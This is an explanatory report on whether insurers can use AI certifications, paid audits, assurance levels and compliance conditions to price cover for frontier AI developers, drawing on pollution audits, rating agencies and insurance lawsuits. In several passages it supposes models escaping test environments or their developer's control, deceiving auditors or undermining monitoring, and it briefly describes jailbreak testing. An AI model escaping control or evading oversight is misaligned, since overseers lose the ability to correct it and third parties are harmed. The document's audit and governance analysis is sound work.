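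There are too few frontier developers for an insurer to tell from their losses whether certified ones are safer. In the running example, careful developers have a 2% chance of disaster each year and careless ones 6%. Even if a certificate separated the two groups perfectly, an insurer would need about 370 years of combined experience in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. With five developers in each group, that would take about 75 years. By comparison, Cyber Essentials had 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, so its holders accumulate 370 years of combined experience in about two and a half days.

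The developers would also change over 75 years. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, and they expect pricing models based on past losses to lag behind. Computer security changes too, but installing updates quickly has been good advice for decades, whereas nobody knows whether a safeguard that contained the models of 2026 will contain those of 2028. A model that evades its developer's control could also cause harm in a way that no earlier claim involved. Insurers could then learn little about the risk even from a long record of claims over copyright and bad medical advice.

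A weaker lesson may carry over to frontier developers. The OHSAS 18001 result makes it plausible that a certificate aimed at a particular harm can reduce that harm, and the ISO 14001 studies show that some certified organizations will do little more than paperwork. An insurer can't use either finding to calculate a discount on a frontier developer's premium.

### The data that would answer the question

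An insurer that covers businesses using AI could run an experiment by offering a premium credit for certification to a randomly chosen half of these customers. It would then compare the claims of everyone who received the offer with those of everyone who didn't, whether or not they certified. Because the offers would be random, careful firms could not select themselves into the group that received them. If the offer cut the share of customers with a claim from 10% to 7%, the insurer would need about 1,350 customers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the change within a year. The comparison would measure the effect of the credit itself, which is what insurers most need to know.

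No insurer covers enough frontier developers for such an experiment. An insurer could instead look at events that happen more often than disasters, such as models escaping a test environment, or at the results of tests the developer has not seen in advance. The same outside team could test a developer before it is certified and again a year later, and test other developers on the same dates for comparison. An improvement would show that the developer's practice had changed. The insurer would still have to judge how much a better test result reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

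Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with their customers' private records. Each entry would describe the system, the harm, the estimated loss and any known causes. American antitrust law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes its own data will give it an advantage. Pooling has worked in medicine, where a project that collected malpractice claims against anesthesiologists led to better practices and helped sharply reduce deaths.

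The report also proposes a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at NIST, modeled on NASA's system for aviation. But it says that developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, and that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. It therefore recommends that governments require developers to disclose severe incidents.

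Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether certified firms have fewer of them. The database fields that Trout and colleagues suggest do not include the certificates or safeguards a company had at the time of an incident. Researchers would also need the same details about companies that had no incident, and a measure of how much each company used AI, since a firm with ten times as many agents has more chances to fail. Marsh McLennan could calculate its ratios only because it had questionnaires from firms with and without claims.

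Anonymity is also a problem, because a report without a company's name cannot be matched to that company's certificate. Someone trusted by both sides would have to link the two before removing the names. The British government has the names of every organization certified under Cyber Essentials but cannot say how many of them were attacked, because nobody has linked those names to reports of attacks.

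## Do auditors paid by the audited tell the truth?

Without claims data on certified AI developers, an insurer that accepts a certificate is mostly trusting whoever issued it. The developer pays the issuer for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, notified-body assessment and the Illinois audit, and would do so under most IVO proposals. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment with auditors who measured pollution from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. It tested how being paid by the audited firm affects auditors' honesty and whether a different arrangement works better.

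### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send its pollution regulator an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and smoke. Auditors needed a state certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many of them.

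The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
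- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the usual arrangement, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just, but the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5% under the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

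The important figure for an insurer is how often an auditor passes something that should fail. Assuming auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the usual arrangement and about 14% under the new one. Suppose the same rates applied to the earlier example of 100 careful and 100 careless developers, and every careful one obtained a certificate. If 65% of the careless ones also obtained it, a developer that became careful would save about $850,000 a year in premium. If only 14% did, it would save about $3 million, three-quarters of the $4 million in losses that its care prevents. Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for AI auditors.

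The plants responded to honest audits by cutting pollution 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Plants just above the limit had little reason to change, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of such cases, compared with more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. An insurer whose premium rose gradually with an auditor's findings might therefore influence more developers than one that set a single pass mark.

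Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which funded the study. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but no longer choose the auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

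### What AI audits could copy

The researchers made the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much effect each one had. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The other changes probably depend on one another. A plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work, and an auditor whose work is checked still gains from a reputation for leniency if the plant can replace it.

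Changing who pays would be the easiest part to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or business customers who rely on the models. It recommends none of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Its many co-authors include Weil, who wants insurers to choose the verifier, and Bri Treece of Fathom, which promotes IVOs. Miles Brundage, the lead author, has since suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", which is close to what Gujarat adopted.

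Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where about 40 audit firms could all do the same job. An AI evaluator may specialize in biological weapons or in models that deceive their users. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An insurer or regulator could draw at random from the auditors qualified in each subject and keep the same auditor with a developer for several years.

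Repeat checks suit AI tests well. Unlike a factory's smoke, which changes by the hour, a saved version of a model stays the same, so a second team can rerun the first team's tests on it. An insurer could pay for a random sample of reruns and give the first team a bonus if the results agree. Repeat checks would work less well for judgments about people, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether, for example, the head of safety can stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues want a body to "audit the auditors", modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, and suggest that it have a second auditor redo some audits with the same access.

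### Three certifiers that missed the problem

Before 2008, banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then pay only the one whose rating it used, so a strict agency risked losing the fee. Pension funds, banks and insurers relied on the ratings, partly because regulators let them hold less capital against highly rated securities. Congress's commission on the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Investors bore much of the loss, and taxpayers rescued AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed many top-rated securities.

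Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite link these errors to the agencies' business interests. One found that an agency's team for monitoring existing ratings judged securities more accurately than its team that dealt with customers, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

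The German certifier TÜV Rheinland failed in another way, by missing a client's fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and paid TÜV Rheinland, as a notified body, to assess its quality system. Surgeons, patients and regulators relied on the resulting CE mark. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. The certifier did not examine PIP's purchase records, which a patient later argued would have revealed the fraud.

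French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, and PIP collapsed. Women in many countries were left with faulty implants, and France's public health insurance paid to remove them there. PIP's liability policy covered only harm in France. This could have happened even if TÜV Rheinland was not lenient, because PIP deceived it and its checks were too predictable to catch the deception. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices. An AI developer that knew when an auditor would test its model, and with which questions, could prepare for the test much as PIP did.

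Ship classification societies come closest to what an insurer of AI developers would want. They set rules for a ship's hull and machinery, inspect the ship, and certify that it complies. The shipowner pays, but marine insurers generally require the certificate, and cargo owners and governments also rely on it. Owners used to avoid expensive repairs by switching to a laxer society, so the leading societies agreed that when a ship moves between them, the new society must obtain the ship's records and insist on any overdue repairs. Port inspectors also board ships themselves and publish how often they detain ships certified by each society. An insurer can use these figures to decide which societies to trust.

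The system can still fail when a shipowner presses for a lenient decision. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a ship carrying lead and zinc, developed cracks in its hull. The society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs, then accepted temporary ones after the shipowner objected. The ship sank days later with cargo worth about $6 million. Shipping law limited the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

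### Who can sue a certifier

A certifier's contract is with its client. Anyone else who relied on a wrong certificate usually has to sue for negligence, and must first show that the certifier owed them a duty of care. Courts are more willing to recognize a duty when the certifier knew who would rely on its work and for what purpose, and less willing when the person suing has lost only money.

The cargo owners in the *Nicholas H* case lost in 1995, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the society owed them no duty of care. Shipowners and cargo owners already divided the risk under international rules and insured their shares. The judges thought that making the society liable would force it to buy another layer of insurance, which shipowners would end up paying for.

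Other courts have been harder on certifiers. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the conviction of RINA, the Italian society that had certified the *Erika*, an oil tanker that broke up off Brittany. An Australian appeal court ruled in 2014 that the rating agency Standard & Poor's was liable to local councils that had bought securities carrying its top rating and lost most of their money.

The PIP cases produced conflicting results. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but must take all necessary steps if it has evidence that a product may not comply. The court left the question of damages for patients to national law. The German patient in that case lost, while a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

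An insurer that relied on a certificate to price an AI policy would have a weak claim against the auditor, because its loss would be purely financial and the auditor might never have heard of it. The insurer could strengthen its claim by getting a letter from the auditor stating that it may rely on the report, or by hiring the auditor itself, so that it could sue under the contract if the work was careless. Either way, the auditor might be unable to pay for most of the loss. A firm that earns $500,000 from an audit is unlikely to have $100 million to cover a disaster it failed to foresee.

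Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of lawsuits could also drive auditors away from the riskiest developers. An auditor might fear being sued by a developer whose share price fell after an honest report. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as it does not leave a gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs near-immunity, which is much broader protection.

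### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can report only on what it has seen. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, the auditor mainly has black-box access, which means sending questions to the model and reading its answers. Gray-box access also covers some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers all of them.

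| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor needs to see | What the auditor can find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment, other systems |
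| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
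| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and premises at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had rerun some of the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues say that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year,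 if significant investment began soon.

The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most to an insurer that fears fraud like PIP's. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is also the first level at which someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. The audits that developers can buy soonest are therefore the easiest to fool, and the developer may still pay the auditor.

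An audit of one product, like a certificate with a narrow scope, may also miss the developer's most dangerous activity, such as the internal testing that led to the Hugging Face hack. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part as a verdict on the whole. They want auditors to examine the company itself, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

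The price need not deter a large developer. An AAL-2 audit costing $1 million would be a quarter of the $4 million premium in the running example, and small compared with the premiums Trout expects for catastrophe cover. A bigger problem is that audit findings go out of date. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools without releasing a new model, so a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to be downgraded automatically when those conditions change.

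### Testing a model without exposing it

Deeper access can put both sides' secrets at risk. If an auditor sends its questions to a model through the developer's servers, the developer could see them and train the next version to answer them well. If the developer gives the auditor the model's weights, the weights might leak or be stolen. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tried a method in which neither side had to trust the other with its secrets.

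AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that had been on general release for a year. Its questions came from an unused reserve that MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, had kept private. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose hardware keeps data encrypted and can prove which program is running. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a procedure that worked roughly as follows:

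1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that the enclave would run.
2. The hardware confirmed that the enclave held that code.
3. Google's weights and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The model answered the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which AVERI could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues separately built a prototype,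 described in *Attestable Audits*, that would also let users verify that the model they are using has passed its audit.

The pilot showed that the method works on a real commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google in some respects. AVERI could not inspect some of the code that ran, because Google kept it secret, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's confirmation. The model fitted on a single chip, and the researchers still have to extend the method to the groups of chips that larger models need. Encryption should add less than 5% to the computing work, based on figures from the chipmaker Nvidia. MINT Research reports that the main expense was people's time spent on legal agreements and code review.

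The method would appeal to an insurer mainly because a developer cannot prepare for questions it has never seen. An outside team could use an enclave to look for weaknesses that the developer's own tests had missed, and reuse its questions the following year because the developer would still not know them. The insurer would still need to confirm that the model in the enclave was the one customers use, a check that Brundage and colleagues expect from AAL-2 upward.

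The method also shows only how a model behaves, not whether managers would delay a launch after a bad result. An insurer would have to learn that from documents and interviews. The insurer might not see the result either. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. Refusing cash makes it more independent than an ordinary paid auditor, but it does not plan to audit the whole industry. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank that runs pilot projects to get auditing started.

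### How many auditors there are

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body, so an insurer cannot simply hire it. Ordinary computer-security auditors are far more plentiful and can check a developer's networks, but fewer of them know how to protect model weights or find weaknesses specific to AI.

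The paper estimates that there are enough people to give most frontier developers a lower-level audit, but not enough if every developer wanted the highest level. It suggests training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. A law that required more audits than the available experts could do well would encourage auditors to cut corners.

The shortage also makes it harder to keep auditors independent. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor with only a handful of possible clients could hardly stay below that limit. Many of the people qualified to lead an audit own shares in a frontier developer, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let shareholders help in smaller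 roles if they disclose their shares.

A strict auditor can lose access to models as well as fees. Developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine an unreleased model, so even an evaluator that takes no fee has a reason to avoid offending them. Under Illinois's audit rule, each developer will still choose its auditor.

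## Can an insurer enforce a compliance condition?

If an investigator finds after an accident that a developer never ran the safety tests it had promised its insurer, the insurer's right to refuse payment depends on the form of the promise and the law that governs the policy.

If a developer states on its insurance application that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it makes a representation, a statement of fact that the insurer relies on when it decides to offer cover. If the developer "warrants" in the policy that it will keep the certificate, it gives a warranty, a promise that is part of the contract. The policy may also make the certificate a condition of cover, which lawyers call a condition precedent.

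| What went wrong | American state law | UK Insurance Act 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| False answer in the application | In most states the insurer can void the policy if the applicant meant to deceive it or the answer materially affected the risk | The insurer can void the policy if the insured was dishonest or reckless; otherwise the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth |
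| Broken warranty | States differ; New York requires that the breach materially increased the risk of a covered loss | Cover stops until the insured puts the breach right |
| Broken condition precedent | The insurer can usually refuse the claim, though some states also require that the breach harmed it | The insurer can refuse the claim |

### When the application was wrong

*Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by the law firm Taft, describes the Illinois rule on false answers on insurance applications as similar to most other states'. An insurer doesn't have to prove dishonesty if the answer mattered enough to the risk, unless its form asks the signatory to certify the answers only to the best of their "knowledge and belief". The insurer must then prove that the applicant knew the answer was false, which puts an executive who never asked the safety team in a better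 position than one who did.

The UK Parliament's *Insurance Act 2015* (2015), which could govern some AI policies written at Lloyd's of London, gives less protection to a business that didn't know a material fact. The business must disclose every material fact that its senior managers or the people who arrange its insurance know, or that a reasonable search would have revealed. Failing that, it must disclose enough to prompt the insurer to ask further questions. A business might therefore have to disclose a warning in its safety team's files even if the executive who signed the form had never seen it.

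If the insurer proves that the insured misled it deliberately or recklessly, it can void the policy and keep the premium. For an honest or merely careless mistake, the remedy follows what the insurer would otherwise have done. If it would have refused cover, it can void the policy but must return the premium. If it would only have charged more, it can reduce the payment:

*share of the claim payable = premium charged / premium it would have charged*

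In the earlier example, a certified developer paid a $3 million premium and an uncertified one paid $5.5 million. Suppose a developer honestly but wrongly believes that its certificate is still valid, pays $3 million and then causes a $100 million disaster. The insurer would pay about $55 million, and the developer would have to cover the other $45 million. In Illinois, an insurer that proved the developer's wrong answer had materially affected the risk could void the policy, and the developer would have to cover the whole $100 million. The Illinois rule is the stronger deterrent, but a developer with $100 million at stake will fight harder in court.

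### When the developer breaks a promise later

Suppose a developer warrants under UK law that it will hold a certificate, loses it on March 1 and regains it on June 1. The insurer owes nothing for a loss in April. It also owes nothing for a loss in July attributable to something that happened during the gap, such as the release of a faulty model in May. This could matter a good deal for AI because a model may cause harm long after its release.

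Section 11 of the Act applies to warranties and other terms that tend to reduce a particular kind of loss, or loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot use a breach of such a term to refuse a claim if the insured shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A developer that skipped a promised test of whether its model helps with biological weapons would therefore still have cover for a copyright claim.

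The insured has to prove a lot to benefit from this rule because, according to the official commentary on the *Insurance Act 2015*, the insurer keeps its defense if the breach could have had some bearing on the risk. If the model helped someone build a weapon, the developer could not keep its cover by arguing that the skipped test would probably have missed the danger. A developer whose certificate lapsed because it paid the certifier late would have a better argument, provided it had kept up every safety practice the certificate required.

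Section 11 does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, and Gurses (2018) treats the classification of clauses as central to the debate over the section. Following a general AI framework might reduce nearly every sort of loss, so an insurer could argue that a promise to follow one defines the risk as a whole and falls outside the section. The parties can also agree to exclude section 11 if the wording is clear and the insurer draws attention to it, but no wording can turn an answer in the application into a warranty.

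An insurer that wants to refuse claims also needs to describe the term properly. Before the Act took effect, Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explained that breach of an ordinary condition entitles an insurer only to damages. These are of little use because the breach itself rarely costs the insurer much. An insurer cannot solve this problem by labeling every term a condition precedent, because a court may reject the label.

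### Travelers v. International Control Services

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers began providing $1 million of cyberattack cover to International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees. ICS had said on its application that it required multi-factor authentication for "administrative or privileged access", and on a separate form that it required it for administrators' access to its servers.

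Attackers hit ICS with ransomware in May. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall. Travelers said it would not have sold the policy if it had known this, and in July it asked a federal court to rescind the contract.

Taft thought Travelers might have trouble winning. The question in the application did not mention servers, and a jury might have accepted a password plus a badge for the server room as two factors. Both forms also contained the "knowledge and belief" wording. No court ruled on these points. Seven weeks after Travelers sued, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS gave up all cover under the policy, and each side paid its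 own legal costs.

The outcome suggests that an insurer can get out of a policy over one specific false answer, even when the law is uncertain. But ICS was a small company, and a long lawsuit could have cost much of the $1 million in dispute. A frontier developer could afford to litigate the wording of the question. Travelers also had to prove an unusually simple fact, because investigators can check whether a server required a second proof of identity.

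### Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health

The insurer Columbia Casualty, a CNA subsidiary, covered the California hospital group Cottage Health System for up to $10 million in privacy claims. For about eight weeks in late 2013, anyone on the internet could read the records of some 32,500 Cottage patients. Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit but reserved the right to seek repayment.

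In its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2015), Columbia Casualty Company blamed server settings that allowed anonymous access and made the records available through Google. Cottage had said in its insurance application that it replaced factory default settings, checked for security updates at least weekly and could detect unauthorized access. It also said it required contractors to have enough money or insurance to pay for a breach. Columbia alleged that these answers were false and that the contractor involved had neither the money nor the insurance to pay.

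The policy tied cover to Cottage's controls in three ways. It treated the answers in Cottage's application as representations. It required Cottage to warrant, "as a condition precedent to coverage", that it would maintain all the controls named in the application. It also excluded losses involving any failure to "continuously implement" those controls. Read literally, the exclusion could apply after a single late update, although companies buy cyber insurance largely because they expect to make such mistakes.

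Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) reproduces the fuller wording, which included exceptions that preserved cover if an employee negligently bypassed a control or if Cottage replaced a control with one at least as effective.

Columbia's first lawsuit failed because its own policy required the parties to try another way of resolving disputes before going to court, and Columbia had not done so. According to Mintz's *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA’s Cyber Insurance Lawsuit* (2015), the court left Columbia free to sue again. Business Insurance (2015) noted that the ruling did not address whether the exclusion was acceptable.

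Columbia sued again in May 2016 and also asked the court to rescind the policy. By then it had spent more than $1 million on legal defense and on responding to the breach, on top of the settlement. A court paused the new case, and Columbia told the Ninth Circuit appeals court that the pause was wrong, according to Law360's *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*. Neither the pause nor the earlier dismissal decided whether the exclusion was enforceable, so an AI insurer that copied Columbia's wording could not cite these rulings as support for it.

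### "Alignment with a recognized AI risk framework"

Some AI policies already contain broader promises than the ones ICS and Cottage made. RT Specialty's *Why AI Hallucinates, and Why That’s Now an Insurable Event*, an insurance broker's guide, lists alignment with a recognized framework, usually NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, among the common conditions of specialist AI cover. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* notes that under such terms, the adequacy of a company's AI governance can affect whether the policy pays as well as what it costs.

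Suppose a developer accepts this condition and follows NIST's framework closely for its public chatbot. Its research team then tests a new model without a written risk assessment, and the model escapes and hacks another company. The insurer refuses to pay, arguing that the developer was not "aligned" with the framework. The developer replies that the framework is voluntary, sets no passing score and leaves room for judgment, so one omission cannot breach the condition. Each side would hire experts to testify about what "aligned" means.

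The developer would probably start with an advantage in an American court. Courts there usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, and the insurer would normally have to prove that the developer had broken its promise. The insurer would also have to prove the breach under UK law. If section 11 applied, the developer could still recover by showing that the missing assessment could not have increased the risk of the escape, but this would be difficult to prove.

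An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help the developer because it is good evidence that the developer met the standard when the auditors visited. The parties could still dispute whether the certificate covered the research team, whether the developer was following the standard on the day of the escape, and whether the minor failures the auditors reported made the developer "unaligned".

If the policy required only "a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate", a judge could decide whether the developer had complied by checking the certificate's date. But a developer with a certificate of narrow scope and a careless research team would also comply.

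A condition that names a dated event, such as an outside laboratory's report before each release, would be more useful than one that requires alignment. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to Lloyd's insurers, Hopkins (2026) suggests similarly concrete questions for insurance applications, such as who will check an AI system's output and what their qualifications are. An insurer could prove that an answer to that question was false much more easily than it could prove a lack of alignment.

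But specific conditions go out of date faster. A developer may replace a safety filter several times in a year, and a promise to keep the original could make its models less safe. Cottage's exception for replacements "at least as effective" would deal with this, but the parties might then argue about which filter was better. The insurer could avoid some of these arguments by requiring its approval before the developer changes the filter.

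### When the victims have a right to be paid

Refusing a claim punishes the developer, but it may also leave injured people with nothing. Legislators often prevent this when they make insurance compulsory. British drivers must insure against injuring other people. If a victim wins in court, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires the insurer to pay, with limited exceptions, even if it could have refused to pay the driver. Many American states stop car insurers from rescinding compulsory cover after a crash, at least up to the legal minimum.

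Weil and Trout both want compulsory insurance for frontier developers. If Congress copied the rule for drivers' insurance, an insurer that proved a developer had breached the condition would have to pay the victims first and then try to recover the money from the developer. Columbia chose to do much the same when it paid Cottage's patients and then sued Cottage. The condition would still be mostly effective against a developer rich enough to repay the insurer.

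Compulsory insurance is most valuable when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes, but in those cases a compliance condition does little to protect the insurer. Suppose a developer with $20 million in assets causes $100 million of harm after breaking a condition. The insurer pays the $100 million and recovers at most $20 million from the developer.

The developer has little to fear whether or not the law protects victims, because it cannot lose more than $20 million. In the earlier example, a condition whose breach the insurer could prove after two out of three losses cost a careless developer an expected $4 million a year. For this developer, the expected cost is $800,000 a year. The rule protecting victims mainly shifts the remaining $80 million loss from the victims to the insurer.

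That gives the insurer a stronger reason to inspect the developer before selling the policy, since it can no longer count on finding a breach afterward. It can still offer premium credits and refuse to renew, because neither takes money from people already hurt. If the law barred the insurer from recovering the money from the developer, even a rich developer could break the condition without paying for the loss.

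### Why firms may write less down

An insurer needs records to prove that a developer breached a compliance condition, but people suing the developer can use the same records. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this risk affects companies after a cyberattack, based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022.

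Companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators, because American law can keep legal advice and preparations for a lawsuit confidential. After a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, many lawyers doubted that investigators' reports would stay confidential. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told the investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

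The reports that did exist gave a flattering picture. Lawyers were more likely to want a report when the company had defended itself well, and they edited the language. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. Several also kept recommendations out of writing. One feared that if a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later victim could point to the other six.

Insurers almost never received the investigators' written findings. They usually got phone calls instead, and one broker described lawyers showing insurers slides but refusing to let them make copies. Some lawyers feared that an insurer would use the documents to deny the claim or raise the premium. Insurers mostly accepted this, partly because they would have to pay if the documents helped someone sue their customer, and partly because they could lose business by insisting. A few had demanded a report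 before paying.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these habits are. But the lawyers, investigators and insurers described the same practice despite their different interests, which makes the main finding credible. The pressure may not have eased since, as an article on JD Supra reports that courts have increasingly ordered companies to hand over investigators' reports. It also warns that sharing a report with an insurer can weaken the report's protection from disclosure.

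AI developers would have similar reasons to be cautious. If a model escaped and the developer's lawyers ran the investigation, the insurer might learn what happened only through a phone call. It would then struggle to prove a breach, as Travelers set out to do.

The interviews give less reason to worry about documents that companies write before an incident, which include most of the compliance documents an AI insurer would use. Some lawyers toned down security assessments, and one told the assessors to leave a damning report in draft. But most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from doing the assessments, because preventing an attack mattered more than avoiding an awkward document. AI developers might likewise keep testing their models but describe the results more gently.

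Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation of a cyberattack whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. An AI insurer could achieve part of this by contract. Existing legal protection covers communications with lawyers and work done for a lawsuit, but not the underlying facts. A condition that depends on server logs or the date of a test could therefore be enforceable even if the developer's lawyers told the investigators to write nothing.

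## Can compliance tell one frontier developer from another?

An insurer could write an enforceable condition that every frontier developer already meets, but they would then all pay the same premium. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework and signed the EU's Code of Practice in full. To charge them different prices, an insurer needs evidence that differs between them because some take more care than others.

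### Nine developers on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators until early June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

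The research group FAR.AI describes a narrower test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much a reliable jailbreak would cost someone who wanted help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

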